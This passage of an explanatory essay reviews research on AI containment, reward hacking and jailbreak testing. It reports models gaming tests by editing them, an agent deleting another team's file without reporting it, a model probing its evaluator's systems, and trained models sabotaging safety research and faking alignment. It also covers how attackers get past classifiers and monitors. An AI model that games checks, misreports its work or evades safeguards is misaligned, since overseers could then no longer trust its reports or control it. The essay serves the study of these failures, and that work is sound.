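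This approach seems a poor fit for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner never sees the screen and has to prepare for whatever might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee. Their agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt alone, the figure was 28%. Text on the screen can't add an action to the plan, but it can still influence which prepared branch the agent takes.

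Another design loses less usefulness but has a weaker claim to certainty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that it loses at most three percentage points of usefulness, but they proved their guarantee for a stricter configuration than the one they measured. The measured version can restore an action that one of its checks has blocked, and can repair an action without checking the result again. It is therefore unknown whether the guaranteed version would be as useful.

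### Is containing a superintelligence impossible?

Even if proofs can cover every route past a kernel, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that proofs can't cover every route open to a machine much cleverer than people. They start their proof by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D would harm people.

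For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that runs T on I and then harms people. The new program does harm only if T stops. A perfect checker, which could always tell whether a program will harm people, could therefore also tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking such a machine would mean checking every possible program, so they conclude that containing it is incomputable.

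*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusion. No procedure can check every program, but engineers routinely prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

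Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues have a point about usefulness, because agents that write and run their own code are already valuable and would lose much of that value if they could run only verified code.

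But their theorem is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. They call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The proof shows that no checker can do both for every program. It still allows for a checker that refuses whatever it can't prove harmless. This is default denial again, and its only mistakes are refusals of harmless programs. CaMeLoT makes the same tradeoff when it rejects safe plans that contain loops.

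*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method of verifying very capable AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use all at once. A checker that refuses doubtful cases, for example, is not complete. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) suggests building AI systems that always halt, which makes it possible in principle to determine whether they are aligned, though they might not be.

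A boundary can also work without any prediction of harm. The seL4 kernel can contain a program that may never stop, because the kernel only has to block access to memory that the program has no right to use. Prediction becomes necessary when the program's output reaches people who will act on it, because the kernel can restrict where a message goes but can't evaluate the advice in it.

### What is lost with more access

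Someone who hears that an agent is "fenced in" should therefore ask whether the fence covers every route or only the ones somebody listed, what must be true of the hardware, settings and staff for it to hold, and what it lets through. Some sandboxes failed to hold AI agents in 2026, and even a sandbox with no other flaw may include a service that fetches software from the internet for the agent. The agent can do anything it can get that service to do, so the service is part of the boundary and needs as much scrutiny as the rest of it.

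Complete isolation avoids this problem, but an AI that nobody can communicate with is useless. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a compromise proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which the AI may answer only yes or no. Even then, twenty answers can form about a million different sequences. If the AI may write freely, a line of 27 letters and spaces has more possible versions than AES-128 has keys. While a large number of possible keys helps keep a message secret, the number of possible outputs is a problem for the defender, because nobody can examine them all in advance. The defender has to check each output as it comes, using a filter or a person, and either may be wrong.

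Each increase in access gives up some of the guarantee. Suppose a user asks an agent to check recent emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. The agent can't plan all its steps in advance, because they depend on text that a stranger may have written. Costa and colleagues suggest having an isolated model read the emails and pass on a single yes or no. A malicious email could then cause a false calendar event, but it couldn't make the agent send a file to the attacker.

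A narrow answer like this is not enough when the user asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a shared to-do list. The agent has to read the instructions themselves, any of which might come from an attacker. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 pieces of work on defences and found that most could not support tasks that depend on context in this way. Developers can limit the agent to a few kinds of action, which leaves some of the list undone. Otherwise they have to rely on the model, or on a person approving each step, to recognise instructions that shouldn't be there.

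## Controlled experiments on reward hacking and specification gaming

An agent that chooses its own steps may finish a task by a shortcut that its users would not have allowed. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model a task with a loophole and counting how often the model uses it. They also test whether forbidding the shortcut in writing makes any difference. They often call taking the shortcut cheating, though the word needn't imply that the model means to deceive anyone.

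### Early experiments

In the best-known early case, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

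In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues trained agents of different strengths on deliberately flawed rewards. The stronger agents often earned more of this proxy reward and less of the true one. In a traffic simulation where the proxy was the average speed of the cars, the larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left some drivers stuck.

Leo Gao and colleagues measured the same problem in language models that year. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder for a small model's scores, the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts.

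These experiments left the flaw in place throughout training. Companies that release models look for cheating and try to fix the graders that reward it, so a released model's cheating rate also depends on how well they did that.

### How often current models cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) detected cheating without asking anyone to judge it. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the model that the instructions took priority. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so any model that passes has cheated.

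After researchers altered a single test value so that honest work couldn't succeed, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects with many files, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the kind of work, so a buyer needs to know which tasks a quoted figure came from. Tasks that can't be completed honestly are unusual, though most programmers have faced a broken test at some point.

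The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The rules limit how the model may do this. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a second AI model read the records of each run and mark any action that broke the rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

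AISI sensibly treats its rates as lower bounds, because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. Asking models about their behavior can't replace monitoring, because when AISI asked models what they had done, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

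One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. A fixed obstacle did stop a persistent model in this case, though AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study of hacking tasks, found much more cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and audited every run individually. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. They passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Newer models may cheat more, but some of the difference could come from the closer auditing.

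The newest figures, which cover more ordinary work, come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

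The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little, but a gap between 1% and 60% is meaningful. A client who hears that two products both "have guardrails" could be comparing models that far apart.

### Whether stronger models cheat more

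Pan's experiments suggest that stronger models will cheat more, but tests of released models have had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues found higher rates of cheating in more capable models overall, although Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend.

One of the strongest models available had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's figures. Faisal also reports that some newer models cheated less often than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

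Evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. The coding company Cursor found that stronger models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, but results on the SpecBench benchmark showed the reverse. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its software tasks.

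These results are easier to understand if we separate the ability to find a loophole from the tendency to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an experiment that measured both. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 kinds of exploit that were not in the training. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%.

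So two models can be equally good at finding loopholes and differ at least fivefold in how often they use them. Better models will probably find more loopholes, as Pan's stronger agents did, but developers can use training to reduce the tendency to exploit them, or let it rise. AISI interprets its own results in much the same way and thinks training methods substantially affect cheating.

A low rate of cheating depends on how well the training carries over to new situations. Rogero reports that in one benchmark, models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance". AISI points out that the same rate of cheating could do more harm in a more capable model, which may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

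### What a written prohibition achieves

The safeguard against cheating that is easiest to apply is telling the model not to cheat. Several researchers have run the same tasks with and without this instruction, or with weaker and stronger versions of it.

| Test | Cheating with no instruction or a weaker one | Cheating with the stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from Rogero: "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
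| METR, from Rogero: use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| METR, from Rogero: "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% |
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues: GPT-5, large projects | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.1, large projects | 55% | 50% |
| Kouremetis: average of 22 models, hacking tasks | 33.0% | 8.5% |

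METR's figures, from June 2025, are the most discouraging. Another prompt told the model that Stanford researchers would use its work against Alzheimer's disease and asked it to take no shortcuts, yet the reward hacking rate was still 70%. All of METR's figures are multiples of 5, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the apparent rise to 95% may be chance, but none of these requests came close to solving the problem.

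A stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. All four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared on these problems told the model in capital letters not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions, and not to shape its code to get past the tests. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 fell less, from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording had no significant effect on scores in the original, solvable tasks.

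Similar wording was far less effective on the large projects. A company that tested its instruction only on short problems would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

The hacking tasks fall between these extremes. Under the strongest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, 14 of the 22 models had no dishonest passes, but the other eight still had some. Kouremetis also found that four models cheated more when told not to. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so a single run could move a model's rate by about 4 percentage points, and some of those four increases may be due to chance.

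The remaining cheating had also shifted from searching the web for published answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which looks like the nearest unblocked strategy. But the overall rate fell by about three quarters, so most of the cheating stopped instead of changing form. The happiness machine in Arbital's story always moves on to its next-best plan, whereas these models often went back to honest work or failed without cheating.

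Instructions not to cheat were unreliable in other tests too. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR's 2026 risk report describes an Anthropic agent that used a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds.

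The differences probably depend partly on whether the model has an acceptable option. An agent given an impossible test can only cheat or fail. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a person and stop. On large projects with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. The closest equivalent on a mountain road is the gravel ramp for lorries whose brakes have failed, rather than the guardrail.

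Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed had the opposite effect, raising their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Their pass rate on the solvable tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, so developers have a reason to allow repeated attempts. Feedback about failures helps an agent find both honest solutions and cheats, much as the clicks of Simon's faulty safe help a safecracker find the combination.

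Restricting agents' access prevented cheating more reliably than giving them instructions. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on solvable tasks because they lacked information that honest programmers use. Read-only access to the tests restored their honest performance but still allowed cheating that didn't require changing the tests.

How much the read-only rule helped depended on the model. More than 79% of the cheating by Claude models consisted of changing the tests, so the rule was particularly effective for Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 cheated in four ways, using each more than 14% of the time, and the rule blocked only one of them.

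### What a prohibition teaches in training

All those instructions were given to models that had already been trained, so nothing the models did changed their weights. A prohibition imposed during training can change the model it is supposed to restrain, sometimes for the worse.

Anthropic published the main experiment on reward hacking in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The main runs used only problems that were hard to solve honestly, so the model learned to cheat sooner.

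The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but its other behaviour changed too. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that scores rose sharply on all the study's tests for misaligned behaviour just when the model learned to reward hack. It sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released earlier, did none of this on the same tests. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

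The researchers then varied what the training prompt told the model about cheating. When the prompt strictly forbade cheating but the model learned to cheat anyway, the wider misbehaviour got worse. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but Anthropic reported 75% to 90% less of the wider misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

A made-up example shows why permitting cheating in the training prompt might work. Suppose a ban cuts cheating from 60 attempts in every 100 to 20. Those 20 attempts still earn high scores, and each one violates the ban, so training reinforces ignoring instructions along with cheating. If the prompt had permitted cheating, training would have reinforced all 60 attempts, but none would have involved disobedience.

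On this account, a ban that stops all cheating in training does no damage, but one that stops only most of it does, because the model is sometimes rewarded for breaking it. This result doesn't fit the guardrail metaphor, since a steel rail that stops 80% of cars is clearly better than no rail, and the cars that break through don't make the next ones harder to stop.

Rogero writes that nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that its developers recommend it as one safeguard among several. The technique also does not stop the cheating, so AI developers still have to find and fix the flawed graders.

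Another experiment suggests that training a model on minor cheating can lead it to cheat in more serious ways. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of low-harm cheating, then gave them chances to cheat in seriously harmful ways. The rate of successful high-harm cheating rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which would make it easier for a habit to carry over between them, so the effect could be smaller in real work.

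Penalizing a model in training for visible reasoning about cheating can likewise teach it to hide the reasoning and carry on cheating.

Cheating can also spread among models without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

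When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem, which agents started with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record had been empty.

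If a reviewer blocks one agent's cheat but leaves it in the shared record, the other agents can see a method they might not have found on their own. The obvious remedy is to remove rejected work from the record, but that would also hide honest mistakes that teammates could learn from.

### Whether the failures are only random errors

A rival view is that most AI failures are random errors, not the product of search. If so, the containment metaphors would fit better. A model that fails at random is like the driver who skids, and a safeguard tested on ordinary use would work about as well as its test results suggest.

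Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the best evidence for this view. They had models attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

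One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent than shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest.

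Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, some simple safeguards, such as averaging several attempts, become more attractive. The researchers found that averaging reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts without reducing bias, so a vote among ten runs can correct a random slip but not a mistake that most of the runs share.

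RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the Hot Mess paper blurs its technical meaning of "incoherence" with the everyday one, and that its experiments could not have justified its conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the main experiment, which groups questions by how long models reason about them, is compatible with other conclusions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the measurements but argued that "incoherence" covers three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

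Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified. When a training goal is badly specified, they expect bias from the flawed goal to dominate as models improve, so they want more research on reward hacking. Their results therefore describe tasks with few loopholes and don't conflict with experiments on tasks that have them. Their programming measure would also miss cheating that passes every test, because it counts failed tests as the error.

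The impossible programming tasks fill that gap. In the contradictory version, the same input has to produce two different results. A careless bug would almost never do this, so random error can't plausibly explain why GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks. Rogero also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training progressed. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

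But a failure that isn't random may come from habit rather than search. Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of the contradictory tasks, mostly by changing the tests, and making the tests read-only worked well against it. A fixed obstacle can stop even a frequent habit if the model seldom looks for another way to cheat.

Researchers could test whether an agent searches for loopholes by closing one and counting how often it uses the others. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 100 runs, 30 times by looking up the answer online and 10 times by other methods, and researchers then cut off its internet access. Before the cutoff, the agent used another method in 10 of the 70 runs where it didn't look up the answer, or one in seven. If it isn't searching, it should use other methods at about the same rate in the other 30 runs, adding roughly 4 cheats for a total of 14. If it is searching, it will find another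 method in most of those 30 runs, and the total will stay near 40.

The researchers would have to cut the connection itself, because a written ban might also make the agent less willing to cheat by any method. Kouremetis found the shift after a written ban, so that result can't answer the question. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides suitable tasks, with planted loopholes whose use researchers can detect automatically. Its experiment varies how much the prompt reveals about a loophole, to test whether a prohibition also prevents exploits its writer did not anticipate.

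## Jailbreak testing: what happens when attackers can adapt

In jailbreak testing, a person or an attacking program usually searches for the loopholes, whereas in the cheating experiments the model found them itself. Jailbreak results therefore show how well a safeguard withstands attacks by outsiders, but not whether the model would look for a way out on its own.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

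The simplest way to test a safeguard is to collect known attacks, run them all and count how many get through. This takes little effort, and developers can repeat it on every new version. But the people who wrote those attacks couldn't see how this safeguard would respond. Adaptive attackers can see its responses and learn from them what it blocks and what it misses, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. They also get many tries, which makes them much more likely to find a rare gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past 12 published defences, and concludes that passing a fixed test is not enough to call a defence robust.

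A fixed test also has a limit: once a model resists every attack in it, the test can't show whether the next model is any better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting a set of known prompt-injection attacks. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored a perfect 1.000. On a set of stronger attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, an attacking program it had trained to keep discovering new strategies.

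Fixed tests remain useful for checking that previously fixed jailbreaks still fail. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Adaptive" attacks can take very different amounts of effort. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries and sees how the defended agent responds. Another attacker in the same tests never queries the target and reuses attacks developed against a different agent. A team of paid specialists working for a month is also adaptive. A company that says only that its product withstood adaptive attacks hasn't said how much effort the attackers made.

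### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published an unusually full record of adaptive tests of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first trial, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to try to get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered prizes of up to $15,000. They wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field.

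Anthropic's summary, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to that model's. The researchers traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, reach the attacker after the classifier flagged the answer.

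This prototype refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run. Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing power used by 23.7%. The 4.4% comes from a fixed test of the practical version, so it can't be combined with the prototype's record of withstanding thousands of hours of adaptive attack.

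In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. The participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

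Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate suspicious users and close gaps. But it announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the quiet start may partly reflect people trying less hard before then.

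Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the target, because a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that target because a novice trying to make such a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps. That is a good reason for weapons of this kind, but Willison's standard is better for harms that need only one answer, and all 339 people in the public trial met it.

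In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three newer designs against the older one. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions and each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
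|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the strongest. If it were as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence of progress, although Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between some of the trials.

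The drop in overhead is much clearer. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing required. In a month's trial on real traffic, it flagged one in 2,000 requests, while the 2025 version caused extra refusals for about one in 260.

Some attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Because the loss varies so much, they expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

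Testers in the paid programme tested the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the programme had found one for the third design in the table either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's results appeared, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

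### Effort as a measure

If skilled attackers nearly always get through eventually, measuring how much work it takes them is more useful than asking whether they can. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen sharply for some. The report compares AISI's attacks on two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

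That progress has been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, Davies (2025) reports that breaking a model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of downloadable models can switch off outside filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show a similar gap between subjects. On a fixed set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. So a report that safeguards have improved fortyfold may be true only of one subject on one company's models.

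More capable models are not reliably harder to break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition, held on Gray Swan's platform, that paid people for getting AI agents to break their rules. In one successful attack, an assistant disclosed another patient's medical records. AISI compared attack success rates from the competition with the models' scores on a science test and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work developers put into it.

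Hours are hard to compare because an expert's hour is worth more than a beginner's. The 7 hours in AISI's test were one kind of effort, and the 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public trial, spread over 339 people of varying skill, were another. The research nonprofit FAR.AI avoids some of this by running the same automated attacks on every model and estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four models:

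- Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can mislead, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two hundred minor variants of one attack are harder to find than two hundred unrelated attacks, because an attacker has to come upon that one small cluster, so the report also estimates the cost of finding a first jailbreak. In a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the automatic grader missed 21 of the 85 that human reviewers had marked as harmful, which suggests that the model may be even cheaper to break than its price per jailbreak implies.

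FAR.AI and Anthropic define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, while Anthropic's trials required an answer to every question. A method that answered seven of Anthropic's eight questions would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

### One model, two results

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing, and both results can be correct. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI's jailbreaks were for cyber misuse, often took only hours to develop, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

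AISI's testers were experts who revised their attacks with help that no ordinary user gets. They could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, they had the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI's tools recombined known building blocks into a huge number of attacks, and its headline prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. FAR.AI says that an expert who learns from what works could probably find many more jailbreaks. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also worked to fix the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported.

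Nobody can tell from these two tests how much of the difference came from skill, inside information or the repairs. An evaluator could measure the effect of inside information by giving one group of experts the classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning, giving another equally skilled group only the public product, and having both attack the same version. Keeping those details private would add a good deal of protection if the second group took ten times as long, but little if both groups took about the same time.

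Real attackers fall somewhere between AISI's experts and FAR.AI's tools. They don't see the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps making suspicious requests, so failed attempts are risky. But they can take as long as they like, and they don't have to report what they find.

### A claim that someone could test

"The guardrail blocks dangerous requests" is hard to test because it leaves out who is making the requests. If it means every request from anyone, AISI's record refutes it for every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025. If it means most requests from people who aren't trying very hard, it is probably true of many products, but it is much less reassuring than it sounds. For the public trial of Anthropic's classifiers, a testable version would read like this:

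In February 2025, 339 people spent a week attacking the classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during that week. The attackers used a public web page, and an automatic grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough to count. Four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, the first of them on the sixth day. One of the four used a universal jailbreak.

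Someone else could repeat that test, or run a harder one, and compare the results. Leaving out any part would make the claim less useful. Without the hours, for example, readers couldn't tell whether four successes was a good result, and without the grader, they might assume criminals could do equally well.

The claim should also include how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses, since a filter that blocked everything would withstand any attack. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users, and lets those users retry their requests on less capable models.

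Developers who can't make jailbreaks harder to find may still be able to make them much less worthwhile by closing gaps quickly, because a jailbreak takes longer to find than to reuse. Suppose a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find. If the developer closes the gap after 30 days, the attacker gets about 100 hours of use for every hour of searching. If the developer closes it within an hour, the attacker gets at most one hour of use for all 7 hours of searching.

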